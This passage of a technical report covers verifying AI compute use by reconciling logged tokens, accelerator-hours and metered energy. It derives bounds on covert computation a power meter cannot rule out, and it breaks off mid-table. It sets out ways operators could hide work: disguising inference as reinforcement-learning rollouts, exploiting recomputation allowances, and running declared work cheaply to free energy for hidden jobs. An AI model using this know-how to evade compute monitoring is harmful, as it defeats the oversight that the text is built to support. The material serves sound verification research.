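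| Chip | Conditions | Tokens per second per node |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | Twelve connected nodes, 2,000-token prompts | 22,300 |
| H200 | Several nodes, production-like load | 17,600 |
| H800 | Public service, 20–22 tokens per second per user | 14,800 |
| H200 | 50 tokens per second per user | 7,900 |
| H20 | 4,096-token prompts | 5,700 |
| H100 | 50 tokens per second per user | 590 |

The highest and lowest rates in the table both come from H100s, and they are almost 40 times apart for models of the same design. The tests differ in several ways, so the effect of any one factor can't be separated from the others. Memory may partly explain the lowest rate, because at one byte per parameter the model needs 671 GB, more than eight H100s can hold. With rates this far apart, a verifier can't rely on a standard number of tokens per H100-hour.

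The rates also go out of date quickly. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, report a 100-fold performance improvement within 26 days of work on a newly released model. This is an extreme case, because software for a new model starts out badly tuned. But a company that kept using a rate measured in the first week would soon greatly overestimate the accelerator-hours needed for the logged tokens, so a lot of hidden use could go undetected.

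### A day of traffic at DeepSeek

DeepSeek has published enough figures to try the conversion on a real service. In the 24 hours from noon on 27 February 2025, its two main models, V3 and R1, read 608 billion input tokens and wrote 168 billion output tokens. DeepSeek gives the average rate per node as about 73,700 tokens per second for reading and 14,800 for writing. The calculation has four steps:

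1. Reading: 608 billion ÷ 73,700 = 8.25 million node-seconds, or 2,292 node-hours.
2. Writing: 168 billion ÷ 14,800 = 11.35 million node-seconds, or 3,153 node-hours.
3. Both together: about 5,445 node-hours.
4. Actual use: an average of 226.75 nodes × 24 hours = 5,442 node-hours.

The difference is about three hours, or 0.05%, which rounding in the published figures easily explains. This close match proves very little, because an average rate is the number of tokens divided by the node-time spent on them, so dividing the tokens by that rate gives the same node-time back. If unlogged requests had taken up a tenth of the nodes' time, the average rates for the logged tokens would have been a tenth lower, and the totals would have matched just as closely.

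A meaningful test needs a processing rate from another source. LMSYS's H100 nodes each read 52,300 tokens per second or wrote 22,300. DeepSeek's service had already cached 342 billion of its input tokens, which leaves 266 billion to process. At the LMSYS rates, these and the 168 billion output tokens should take about 3,505 node-hours, so the logged tokens don't account for more than 1,900 node-hours, or 36% of the total. There is no reason to suspect DeepSeek of hidden use. It used a different chip, and its traffic was far less regular than a benchmark's, with prompts of all lengths and changing numbers of users, which could explain the difference.

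If the verifier forgets about caching and treats all 608 billion input tokens as new, the expected time rises to about 5,322 node-hours, within about 2% of the true figure. The match is closer only because the cached tokens add about 1,800 node-hours of work that the nodes never did, which happen to cancel most of the error in the rates. A small residual is therefore reassuring only if someone has checked each part of the sum.

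Baker and colleagues suggest a route that doesn't need a token rate:

accelerator-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

Utilisation here means the fraction of the chip's peak arithmetic speed that goes into useful operations. At 74 billion operations per token, DeepSeek's 434 billion uncached tokens come to about 3.2 × 10²² operations. A node of eight H800s at full speed would need about 560 hours for that, so utilisation over the 5,442 node-hours was about 10%. The true figure is higher, because the 2N estimate leaves out attention to earlier tokens. Even so, a verifier who assumed 50% utilisation, which Baker and colleagues call common in training, would account for only about 1,130 of the 5,442 node-hours.

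Baker and colleagues want the verifier to assume a high utilisation. If the verifier assumes a low one, an operator with more efficient software can do the declared work quickly and use the spare hours in secret. However, assuming a high one means that honest operators may fail the test, as DeepSeek would have done here. To address this, they suggest using the best utilisation achievable in practice and, if necessary, helping the operator to reach it. Operators may also have honest reasons for low utilisation, such as using smaller batches to give users faster answers.

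A company checking its own staff can do better, because it can replay a sample of ordinary traffic on a few of its nodes and time it. If the measured rate were off by 5%, the error on DeepSeek's day would still be about 270 node-hours, or roughly 90 accelerators running around the clock. The company would have to repeat the measurement after each software update and at different times of day, since batches shrink when traffic is low. It would also have to trust the token counts, because false log entries would hide hours spent on other work.

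Matching is also harder when nodes switch between serving users and other work, as DeepSeek's did. The service used 278 nodes at its busiest, and at night the company moved some of these to research and training. If all 278 had served users for 24 hours, they would have supplied 6,672 node-hours, about 1,230 more than the service used. DeepSeek's token totals cover all requests from its website, app and API, but they don't account for any of the hours that went to research.

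### Inference inside research jobs

Those research hours probably cause the largest classification problem in the balance, because much of what AI companies call training is now inference. In *reinforcement learning*, a model practises on tasks and learns from its results. Each step begins with the *rollout* stage, in which the model writes answers to a batch of prompts. A program or another model scores the answers in the reward stage, and the training stage then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Rollouts use the same serving software as a public service but with a different load, according to *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026).

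Rollouts take most of the training time. In the runs that He and colleagues measured, their share was 91% for a mathematics model and 84% for a coding model with answers of up to 16,000 tokens, and above 95% with answers of 32,000 tokens or more. Shares are lower in other systems. *RollPacker* (2025) reports 71% for a task in which a language model judged the answers, plus 7% for the judging, and *SortedRL* (2026) reports that rollouts can take 70% of computing resources with answers of up to 16,000 tokens. Scoring may also be inference. In *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, a typical 413-second step spent about 300 seconds generating answers, 85 judging them, 18 generating short guidance for them and about 10 updating the model.

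These shares depend on whether one counts hours or operations. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) splits the operations into

F(total) = F(rollout) + F(update) + F(reward)

where each part grows with the size of the model and the number of tokens. Writing a token takes about 2N operations, and learning from one takes about 6N on the usual estimate. If the system learns once from every token it writes and scoring costs almost nothing, rollouts account for only a quarter of the operations. They can still take most of the hours, because decode leaves the arithmetic units waiting for memory. A verifier who divided a job's time in proportion to its operations would greatly underestimate the inference in it.

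In the invented cluster, suppose 3,000 of the 6,200 hours of training and experiments went to reinforcement learning. If 84% to 91% of that time was inference, it accounts for about 2,500 to 2,700 hours, more than six times the residual of 400. Even if nobody is hiding anything, the requests may never reach the access log, because the training program calls its own copy of the model directly. *Synthetic data*, text that a model writes to train other models, presents the same problem. So do evaluations, which can put thousands of questions to a model in a single job.

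A secret copy of the model would be hard to spot among such jobs. The scheduler record would show a research job, the chips would be busy, and the serving software would be typical of research jobs. *ReFlow* (2026) notes that recent systems increasingly run rollouts and training at the same time on separate accelerators. A large group of chips in a "training" job may therefore do only inference, as a secret copy's would. In older systems the same chips alternate between rollouts and training, which at least gives their activity a regular pattern.

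Leaving research out of the log therefore badly weakens the comparison between compute and logged tokens. The simplest repair is to have research programs log token counts too, even if they don't store the text. The verifier can then compare the counts with what the job produced. A reinforcement-learning run needs its rollouts for the next update, so the researchers should be able to show the answers it trained on, with their scores. An insider's private conversations with the model would produce no such record.

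The number of training steps alone would not be enough to estimate how many tokens a run generated, because answers can get longer during training. He et al. found that the average answer grew from about 1,000 tokens to 10,000 over 320 steps. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) gives a typical batch size of about 8,000 answers for a model with 32 billion parameters. At that batch size, one step would generate about 8 million tokens at the start of the run and 80 million at the end. An estimate that used the early figure for every step would leave most of the later inference unexplained, while one that used the late figure would account for far more inference than took place.

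The idle term is also hard to separate out. In the reinforcement-learning systems that He and colleagues examined, more than 46% of GPU resources went unused. Answers in a batch differ greatly in length, and chips that finish early have to wait for the longest one. In one step, the first GPU to finish sat idle for about 76% of the rollout stage. The scheduler record shows that GPU as allocated the whole time, so the verifier needs activity readings from inside the job to tell waiting from work.

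### Declared and executed operations

Counting arithmetic operations does not fully avoid these arguments about labels. The count doesn't depend on who requested the work, but chips often carry out more operations than a job strictly needs. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a data centre that declares a training run of 10²⁵ operations when its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵.

The extra half can have an innocent explanation. During training, a chip runs the model forwards to get an output, then works backwards to find out how to change the weights. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so engineers often discard some and calculate them again. Baker and colleagues call the unique operations *model operations* and all the operations the chip performs, including repeats, *hardware operations*. A declaration based on the model's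 size and the number of training tokens normally covers only the model operations.

A verifier who doesn't know about the repeated work will see a residual of 5 × 10²⁴ operations and raise a false alarm. But if the verifier routinely accepts 50% extra, an operator who stored the results instead of repeating the work could spend those operations on hidden inference. At 74 billion operations per token, they would be enough for at most about 68 trillion tokens, or five months of DeepSeek's published traffic. Inference uses a chip's arithmetic units much less efficiently than training does, so the same hours would yield several times fewer tokens, though still an enormous number for a small group of people to use in secret.

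Baker et al. suggest capping the ratio of hardware operations to model operations. The strictest cap would ban repeated work, but they say this would make training substantially less efficient. For inference, they expect the two counts to be equal by default, but there are exceptions. In speculative decoding, the model also performs operations on guesses that it rejects and that don't appear among the output tokens. Some reinforcement-learning systems discard rollouts that have become too old and rebuild the key-value cache whenever the weights change. He et al. count both as wasted GPU resources, and a log of finished answers wouldn't include them.

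The verifier can settle much of this by examining the job. Baker and colleagues propose analysing the declared code, or rerunning parts of it with software that counts the operations. This gives a ratio for each job instead of a general allowance. A company's own security team can read the training code to see whether it repeats calculations, provided that someone besides the people who wrote the code understands it.

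## Predicting energy use from logged work and measuring it

A chip cannot compute without drawing power, and the utility that sells the power keeps its own record. Electricity can therefore provide a second check on the log. The energy balance for a site over some period is

metered energy = Σ(logged tokens × energy per token) + other declared work + idle draw + overhead + residual

The sum runs over every model and type of traffic in the log, since energy per token differs between them. Other declared work covers training, experiments, evaluations and crashed jobs. Idle draw is what chips and servers use when they have no work to do. Overhead is what the building uses for things other than computing, mostly cooling and converting electricity between voltages. A meter measures the left side, and the first four terms on the right are predictions.

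### From the grid connection to the chip

The utility's meter sits where the site joins the grid. Past the meter, some of the power goes to chillers, pumps and lights. Transformers and backup batteries turn a little more into heat before the rest reaches the power distribution units, which feed the server racks. Each server has its own power supplies, and regulators on its boards lower the voltage again for the chips. The table's error figures for the utility and rack meters are assumptions.

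| Meter | What it includes | Typical reading interval | Error | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility meter | The whole site | 15–30 minutes | 0.5% (assumed) | The utility |
| Rack power distribution unit | All equipment in one rack | Seconds to minutes | 1% (assumed) | Data-centre staff |
| Server management controller | One server, with its fans and power-supply losses | 1 second | Depends on the server | Cluster administrators |
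| Sensor on the accelerator | One accelerator board | 0.1 second | About 5% | Cluster administrators, through the chip maker's software |

*TokenPowerBench* (2025) presents a tool that measures the power language models use by combining readings from chips, servers and racks. It describes the server and rack readings as coarse-grained. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) describes a server with two GPUs whose controller reports power for the whole machine and for its processors, memory and fans. No sensor separately measures conversion losses, the drives or the circuit board, so engineers can find their combined power only by subtracting the measured parts from the total.

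A separate laboratory meter can be much more accurate. *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (2025) used one connected to the four power supplies of a server with four H100s, and recorded its readings every 0.1 seconds. The meter's rated error is 0.07% of the reading plus 0.04% of the measuring range. For a power supply that delivers 1,000 W, with the range set to about 4,000 W, that is roughly 2.3 W, or 0.23%.

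Baker and colleagues note that a few standard meters can cover a whole data centre, while precise metering of each accelerator may require altering every server to fit a sensor between the chip and its power supply. But site meters also count the energy used by ordinary processors, network chips and cooling, which a verifier has to estimate before working out how much the accelerators used. An inspector would also have to look for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators. The cooling equipment and the heat leaving the building offer a rough cross-check.

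The verifier also cannot rely on subtracting a fixed allowance for overhead. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* notes that the operator controls the fans, clock speeds and idle states, and so could keep the real overhead below the allowance and use the difference for hidden work.

### Nvidia's 60% figure

Data-centre engineers express overhead as *power usage effectiveness* (PUE), the energy the whole site uses divided by the energy that reaches the computing equipment. Google reports an average PUE of 1.09 across its data centres, so about 8% of the electricity does not reach the computing equipment.

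*Data centers use as little as 60% of power consumed* (Cawley, 2026), an October 2026 article on the news site TechRadar, reports Nvidia's claim of a much larger loss. The 60% figure appears on a page where Nvidia promotes its power-management software. The page describes a "representative" site with 100 MW of grid power, of which 20 MW goes to facility overhead, 10 MW to losses in the racks, and 10 MW to failures, restarts and checkpointing (saving a training run's progress). This leaves 60 MW for AI work.

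This is a power budget, not a measurement of energy, and it comes from a vendor that sells products to reduce the loss. Nvidia's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* repeats the 60% but attributes the loss to cooling and racks, without mentioning failures, so the breakdown is probably rough. Budgets also differ from actual use because operators reserve enough power for every rack to run at its maximum. In one Nvidia illustration, 170 kW of a 540 kW budget goes unused.

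If the losses were that large, a site meter would be a poor check on AI use. A 5% error in the verifier's estimate of the 40 MW of losses would alone contribute 2 MW to σ. The smallest reliably detectable hidden load (3.29σ) would then be 6.6 MW, or 11% of the power used for AI work. At a site with Google's PUE, a 5% error in the overhead would contribute only about 0.4 MW to σ.

The 10 MW for failures is the hardest part to account for. Meters closer to the chips can exclude cooling and rack losses, which happen outside the chips. But failed runs draw power in the accelerators themselves, and the verifier cannot distinguish them from unlogged use by metering power alone, so the job records are still needed.

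### The sensors on the chips

Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested the power sensors on more than 70 Nvidia GPUs. For the cards in their laboratory, they placed an external meter between the power supply and the GPU and recorded 5,000 readings a second while switching an artificial load on and off.

The built-in sensors were usually within about 5% of the true power. Nvidia's documentation lists an accuracy of 5 W, but a 5% error on an H100 drawing 700 W is 35 W. The error probably comes from the small resistor that measures the current, which would make it a calibration error that differs between cards but stays nearly the same on any one card. Across 1,000 chips with independent errors, the combined error would shrink to about 0.16% of total power, although Yang and colleagues warn that the errors may not average out.

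Timing caused larger errors. On the A100 and H100, the sensor reported average power over only the last 25 milliseconds of every 100. When Yang and colleagues ran nine ordinary programs once each and used the readings uncorrected, the energy figures were wrong by 39% on average. Repeating each program, inserting short delays and discarding the start-up period reduced the error to 4.9%, roughly the amount the resistor explains. On the GH200, which combines a GPU with a CPU, one of the two "GPU power" readings covered both. The gaps between measurements probably matter less on a busy cluster, because brief samples of a long, irregular load should come close to its average.

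Newer studies avoid some of these problems by using a GPU counter that continuously adds up energy use. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) uses this counter instead of power readings averaged over a second because those readings miss short bursts of decoding.

For *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), researchers compared the GPU's own power readings with those of a smart plug, collecting 13,571 pairs over 49 runs on a workstation. After they excluded runs with heavy processor use, the relationship was

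wall power ≈ 0.97 × GPU reading + 76 W

The rest of the computer draws the 76 W. A slope near 1 means the sensor tracked changes in GPU power well. Since a power supply loses some of the power it draws, wall power should rise by slightly more than 1 W for each extra watt the GPU uses. The slope of 0.97 therefore suggests this sensor read a few per cent too high, which is consistent with the 5% error that Yang and colleagues found. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) also uses a 5% error for Nvidia's readings.

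### Energy per token

In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) report the largest recent set of measurements. They ran 46 models on H100 and B200 GPUs in 1,858 configurations, using the same kind of serving software as commercial services. For language models, they waited until the server was fully loaded, then divided the GPUs' energy use by the number of output tokens. The resulting figure per output token therefore includes the energy GPUs use to read prompts, but excludes the energy used by CPUs, fans and cooling.

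Qwen 3 32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, used 0.151 joules per token on one B200 GPU in ordinary conversation with a batch size of 512, and 0.209 joules with a batch size of 128. Reasoning through problems took 0.312 joules per token at the same batch size of 128, partly because longer answers need more memory. Reasoning answers were also about 11 times as long, so each took 2,192 joules, compared with 95 for a conversational answer at a batch size of 512.

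| Change | Effect on GPU energy per token |
|---|---|
| Larger batches | Up to 3–5 times lower |
| Mixture-of-experts model instead of an ordinary one of similar total size | 3.6 times lower in one comparison |
| B200 instead of H100, with the same limit on response time | Median 35% lower, but from 82% lower to 53% higher |
| 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers | From 29% lower with large batches to 56% higher with small ones |
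| Images in the prompt | 1.1–5.2 times higher |
| Video in the prompt | 1.3–15 times higher |

A verifier who applies the conversation figure of 0.151 joules to a service that mostly handles reasoning will predict less than half of the energy the service needs and raise a false alarm. Applying the reasoning figure to a service that mostly handles conversation would overestimate its energy use by enough that it could hide another service as large as the logged one.

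The log has to record at least the model and the number of tokens of each kind. *Long Live the Librarian!* (2026) relates the GPU energy of each call to the number of tokens written, prompt tokens loaded from the cache, and prompt tokens processed from scratch. The verifier also needs the batch size over time, which usually comes from the serving software rather than the log.

### Google's median prompt

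In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured the energy use of a real service instead of a benchmark. In May 2025, the median text prompt to Google's Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours (864 joules). Accelerators used 0.14 watt-hours, CPUs and memory 0.06, idle machines kept ready for sudden demand 0.02, and data-centre overhead 0.02.

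The measurement had four steps:

1. List every model that serves the app, including small ones that rank answers or direct prompts.
2. Find the jobs that run these models and the machines assigned to those jobs.
3. Measure the machines' power at their power supplies, multiply it by the time assigned to each model, and multiply again by the PUE.
4. Divide the energy by the number of prompts.

This is close to a reconciliation because it joins power readings to job records and a count of requests. It shows that a large company can collect all three across its whole fleet. However, step 4 assigns all the energy to the counted prompts, so unlogged use would leave no residual, as with DeepSeek's published token rates.

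To compare total energy use with the logs, a verifier also needs the mean energy per prompt rather than the median, preferably for each model separately. Some prompts use far more energy than others, and Elsworth and colleagues chose the median so that these would not distort their estimate for a typical user. Multiplying their median of 0.24 watt-hours by the number of prompts would probably underestimate the total.

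The energy measured for the same service depends heavily on what the measurement covers. When Elsworth and colleagues counted only accelerators, and only in the most efficient tenth of data centres, the median fell to 0.10 watt-hours. Across the whole fleet, the accelerators alone used 0.14 watt-hours, 40% more, so a figure from one of Google's data centres would be unreliable at another.

Energy figures go out of date, as token rates do. Google's energy per median prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, mostly because of changes to the models. Nvidia reports that software raised performance per watt on DeepSeek V4 by up to five times in one month.

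### Predicting energy from operations

A verifier can also calculate the energy from the work itself. Karfakis, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TokenJoule*, use the formula

E = Σ Nᵢeᵢ + P(static) × T

Here Nᵢ is the number of operations of one type, or of bytes moved to or from one type of memory, and eᵢ is the energy each one takes. P(static) is the power the chip draws even when idle, and T is the running time. On an A100, a basic arithmetic operation takes 0.70 picojoules, and fetching one byte from main memory takes about 105 picojoules, or about 150 times as much.

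The formula was off by 3.4% on average for inference on one GPU and by 6.8% for inference spread over several. On measurements published by another team, it was off by 9.5%, compared with 16.1% for that team's own method. These are good results, but the first two were checked against the GPUs' built-in sensors, so they would not reveal any error in the sensors themselves. The tests also used steady, repeated workloads, which are easier to predict than live traffic. Karfakis and colleagues found that runs of nearly equal length could differ up to 6.6-fold in energy per GPU, so multiplying accelerator-hours by an average power would be a crude substitute for the formula.

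The energy use of training is easier to predict than that of inference. In *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation*, Enskat and Wiesner (2026) predicted GPU power from the fraction of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that training achieves. Across almost 3,000 training runs on six types of GPU, a straight line for each type predicted power with an error of about 10%. A separate line for each number format and batch size reduced the error to about 1%, but they calculated that error on the same runs they used to fit the lines. They expect the method to fail for decoding, where memory matters more than arithmetic.

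### Three ways to account for computation

Baker and colleagues describe three options for a verifier who has sensors outside the chips and has separately confirmed that the declared work took place.

Option A is the calculation already tried on DeepSeek's traffic. It counts active accelerator-hours and assumes the operator ran the declared work about as efficiently as possible. An electricity meter on each server's supply can provide the count, and it doesn't need to be very accurate because it only has to show that a chip was on.

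Option B estimates the number of operations from the energy itself:

total operations = energy × operations per joule

To be safe, the verifier assumes that the chips performed many operations per joule and that the declared work repeated few or none of its calculations. The difficulty is that operations per joule vary widely. In Enskat and Wiesner's tests, an A100 training with a batch size of 128 achieved 28.1% of its peak speed at 307 W. With a batch size of 1, it achieved 0.4% at 189 W. The chip therefore performed about 40 times as many operations per joule with the larger batch.

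Baker and colleagues think the error may be small once the verifier knows the type of work. A reading would then imply one number of operations if the chip was training and another if it was doing inference, and the operator would have to produce results matching one of them. Smaller influences would remain, such as temperature, which made Meta's training speed vary by 1–2% with the time of day.

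Option C also counts active hours, but only if the pattern of power or data traffic matches what the declared work should produce. It doesn't require a general efficiency figure, but it relies on the assumption that an operator cannot fit the declared work into fewer hours while keeping the same pattern. Baker and colleagues say researchers still have to test this assumption.

The options can partly support each other. For example, an unexpected pattern under option C might reveal that the operator had found a more efficient method than option A allowed for. But options A and B conflict for training, because option B assumes that calculations aren't repeated, and the fastest training often repeats them. For a company checking its own staff, option A with measured rates is probably the most practical, and the company can use total energy as a separate check.

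### A worked example for one site

An energy balance can also be calculated for the hypothetical cluster of 1,000 accelerators on the same day. Suppose that its log lists 72 billion output tokens and that serving them takes 0.5 joules per token at the server, including the energy used to read prompts. Serving then uses 3.6 × 10¹⁰ joules, or 10,000 kWh. The other declared work and crashed jobs took 7,200 accelerator-hours at an average of 1 kW per accelerator, including a share of the power used by the rest of the server. Idle accelerators drew 0.25 kW each over 2,400 accelerator-hours. The engineers' hidden copy of the model used the remaining 400 accelerator-hours at 0.75 kW per accelerator.

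| Term | Energy (kWh) | Relative error | Error (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility meter | 21,700 | 0.5% | 109 |
| Logged inference | 10,000 | 7% | 700 |
| Other declared work and crashed jobs | 7,200 | 10% | 720 |
| Idle draw | 600 | 10% | 60 |
| Overhead | 3,600 | 5% | 180 |
| Residual | 300 | – | 1,028 |

The 7% is close to the average error that Karfakis and colleagues found for inference on several GPUs, and the 10% for other work is what Enskat and Wiesner found without detailed calibration. The remaining errors are assumptions. If all of them are independent,

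σ = √(109² + 700² + 720² + 60² + 180²) ≈ 1,028 kWh

The hidden copy used 300 kWh, less than a third of σ. With the alarm threshold at 1.645σ, the copy would raise the chance of an alarm that day from 5% to about 9%. The smallest reliably detectable loss is 3.29σ, or about 3,380 kWh, enough to run nearly 190 accelerators for 24 hours.

Even a perfect utility meter would lower σ only from 1,028 to 1,022 kWh, because nearly all the error comes from predicting how much energy the declared work should have used. If the prediction errors are calibration errors, a month of readings wouldn't help much either. Calibration errors cancel out when the security team compares one day with another, so a copy that started suddenly might show up as a jump in the residual. But a change in the mix of prompts could cause the same jump.

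If the scheduler record shows the 400 hidden hours as idle, the verifier will expect each hour to use 0.25 kWh. That accounts for 100 kWh of the hidden copy's energy and reduces the residual to 200 kWh.

Now suppose the company meters each server, which removes building overhead from the balance, and carefully measures the energy its own workloads use. If the server meters all err by 1% in the same direction, and the errors are 2% for logged inference, 3% for other work and 10% for idle draw, σ falls to about 350 kWh. The detectable loss is then about 1,150 kWh a day, or the energy used by 64 accelerators. To detect the engineers' 300 kWh reliably in one day, the company would need a σ of about 91 kWh, or 0.5% of its servers' total energy use.

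## How much hidden computation a power reading leaves possible

An operator who wants to hide work can bias the errors in the energy balance. If the verifier doesn't know exactly how much energy the declared work should take, the operator can run that work with as little energy as possible and use the energy saved for something else. σ doesn't cover this, because it describes accidental errors, which are as likely to raise the residual as to lower it.

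*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham) calculates how much an operator could gain in this way. Covert capacity, the name used here for the paper's β, is the most hidden computation that a power reading cannot rule out, as a fraction of what the machine could do in the number format of its declared work. If β is 0.5, hidden work equal to half of what the machine could do in that format could be running, and the power reading would still be consistent with the operator's account.

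They assume, in the verifier's favor, that the meter is tamper-proof and free of error, and that some other check, such as recomputation, has confirmed that the declared work ran. The operator controls everything else, including the software, the data, the clock speed and the fans.

### Why one reading fits many workloads

The starting point is a simple model of a chip's power:

P = r × F + P₀

F is the number of arithmetic operations per second, r is the energy each operation uses, and P₀ is overhead, the power the machine draws for everything other than computing.

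Suppose a chip draws 300 W and the verifier knows that 100 W of this is overhead. The other 200 W could be 100 trillion operations per second at 2 picojoules each (a picojoule, or pJ, is a trillionth of a joule), or 200 trillion operations per second at 1 pJ each. The meter shows 300 W in both cases. Watching for a month doesn't help, because averaging removes noise in the meter but cannot separate the number of operations per second from the energy each one uses.

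The physics of r explains why it varies. Chips compute by switching tiny circuits between 0 and 1, and every switch charges or discharges a small capacitance. The power this takes is αCV²f, where C is the total capacitance of the circuits, α the share of it that switches in one clock cycle, V the supply voltage and f the clock frequency. A chip that completes N operations per cycle has F = N × f, so

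r = αCV² ÷ N

The clock frequency cancels out, but it still matters indirectly because a faster clock needs a higher voltage. The operator can influence every remaining quantity. The number format affects both C and N, the numbers being multiplied affect α, and where the data are stored affects C. A meter outside the chip doesn't measure any of these separately.

### How far the energy per operation varies

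Kimpson, Baker and Graham measured r on an Nvidia A100 while it multiplied large matrices, the main arithmetic in AI models. Across 60 combinations of number format, input values and data location, energy use ranged from 0.786 pJ to 19.5 pJ per operation, a factor of about 25.

| What changes | Ratio of highest to lowest energy per operation |
|---|---|
| Number format, from 32-bit to 8-bit | 13.5 |
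| Values being multiplied | 1.88 |
| Data in the chip's cache or in main memory | 1.04 |
| Clock speed, and with it voltage | About 1.5 (assumed) |

The first three ratios multiply to 26.5, close to the measured range, so their effects are almost independent. The fourth is an estimate from typical supply voltages. The researchers could not set the clock speed on the cluster, which stayed within about 3% of one value throughout.

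A chip's power use depends on the input values even when the number of multiplications stays the same, because flipping bits takes energy and multiplying zeros flips hardly any. Gregersen, Patel and Choukse, in *Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs*, changed an A100's power by up to 38% by changing only the input values, and saw the same trends on an H100 and a V100. According to *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022), the values themselves matter less than how much they change from one row or column to the next. In *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* (2025), an H100 stayed below 200 W when multiplying zeros but quickly reached its 350 W limit with random numbers.

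Data location made little difference in the A100 test because multiplying large matrices involves many operations for every byte fetched. It would matter more for work that waits on memory, such as decoding. Even for large matrices, moving data can use a noticeable share of the energy. In *Joule is FLOP*, Liu, Mo and colleagues (2026) found that it took 17.9% of the energy of one large multiplication on a B200 running standard software. Their own program moved less data and used 5.5% less energy in total for the same multiplication.

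Liu and colleagues also tested a model that ignores all this and assumes a fixed energy per operation. On the B200, its predictions were off by 5.9% on average and by 25% at worst. A model that used counts of individual events inside the chip and accounted for voltage was off by 0.69%. That accuracy would be useful to a verifier, but the event counts come from the chip's own counters, which the operator controls.

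Measured voltage on a modern GPU stays nearly flat at low clock speeds and climbs steeply near the maximum. How much power an operator can save by slowing the clock therefore depends on the starting clock speed, so the single clock ratio that Kimpson, Baker and Graham had to assume probably won't fit every chip.

### Two limits on hidden work

The bound needs a few quantities, all for the same machine over the same period.

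| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| C_max | Operations the machine could do at peak speed in the declared number format |
| h | Declared utilisation: declared operations divided by C_max |
| r_hi, r_lo | The highest and lowest plausible energy per declared operation |
| r_cov | The lowest energy at which the operator can add one hidden operation |
| ΔE₀ | The gap between the highest and lowest plausible overhead energy |
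| γ | Peak speed in the hidden work's number format, divided by peak speed in the declared format |

The first limit comes from energy:

1. An honest operator might have expensive declared work and high overhead. The verifier has to accept any total up to that level, or it will accuse honest people.
2. An operator with cheap declared work and low overhead uses less than this. The saving is at most h × C_max × (r_hi − r_lo) + ΔE₀.
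3. Each hidden operation costs at least r_cov, so the saving pays for at most [h × C_max × (r_hi − r_lo) + ΔE₀] ÷ r_cov of them.
4. Dividing by C_max turns this number into a fraction of the machine's capacity.

The second limit is time. The declared work occupies at least a fraction h of the period, which leaves at most 1 − h for anything else. If the hidden work uses a faster number format, the machine gets through γ times as many operations in that time. The hidden work has to respect both limits, so the smaller one counts:

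β(h) = min[ h(r_hi − r_lo)/r_cov + ΔE₀/(r_cov·C_max), (1 − h)γ ]

More declared work raises the first limit, because small uncertainties in the energy of each operation add up, and lowers the second, because the machine has less time to spare. An idle machine has plenty of time for hidden work but very little energy uncertainty to conceal it. At full utilisation, β is zero however uncertain the energy is, because the machine has no capacity left for hidden work.

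The worst case lies where the two limits are equal. If s stands for (r_hi − r_lo)/r_cov and b for ΔE₀/(r_cov·C_max), this happens at

h* = (γ − b)/(s + γ), where β* = γ(s + b)/(s + γ)

The operator decides how much work to declare, so β* is the only guarantee a verifier can give in advance. After the declaration, the verifier knows h and can use β(h) for that day.

### The result for an A100

Kimpson, Baker and Graham assume that the declared work uses 16-bit numbers and that the verifier has confirmed this. This confirmation narrows the range of energy per declared operation from 0.786–19.5 pJ to 1.10–2.19 pJ.

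To find r_cov, they ran a fixed amount of declared work in a ten-second window, added varying amounts of extra work, and measured how much the total energy rose per extra operation. Each extra 8-bit operation used 0.53 pJ, and they use the lower confidence limit, 0.51 pJ. Dividing total energy by total operations would have given a higher figure by attributing to the hidden work some of the idle power that the chip draws anyway.

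The overhead estimate comes from 25 readings of the card in five idle states. The lowest was 62.9 W, on a cold card, and the highest was 96.2 W, just after heavy work. Widening this range by 5% at each end to allow for sensor error gives 59.8 to 101.0 W, a gap of 41.2 W. The published peak speeds are 312 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion for 8-bit, so γ is 2.

With these figures the worst case is at 42% utilisation. In one second:

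1. The declared work is 42% of 312 trillion, or about 131 trillion operations.
2. Running them at 1.10 pJ instead of 2.19 pJ saves about 143 joules. Low overhead saves another 41, for a total of 184 joules.
3. At 0.51 pJ each, 184 joules pay for about 361 trillion hidden operations.
4. The machine is free for 58% of the second. At 624 trillion operations per second, that is also room for about 361 trillion.
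5. Dividing 361 trillion by 312 trillion gives β* = 1.16.

The result can exceed 1 because capacity is counted in 16-bit operations, while the hidden work uses 8-bit operations, which run twice as fast. If the hidden work also had to use 16-bit numbers, r_cov would be 0.76 pJ and γ would be 1, and the worst case would fall to 0.66 at 34% utilisation.

β is smaller at most other levels of utilisation. It is about 0.47 at 10% and 0.20 at 90%. From 42% upwards, though, the meter contributes nothing, because the time limit is already the lower of the two and anyone can work that out from the chip's data sheet.

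A matched-energy test on a second A100 showed that it is physically possible to hide at least 0.41 of a machine's capacity. If the measured ranges are right, the worst case for this kind of chip is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16 of the machine's capacity. Either figure is a poor result for a verifier who hoped to rely on a power meter.

### What each added check buys

A verifier can lower β by learning more about the declared work or by making assumptions about the hidden work. Each row in the table includes everything in the rows above it.

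| Added check or assumption | What it changes | Worst-case β |
|---|---|---|
| Power meter and confirmed number format | – | 1.16 |
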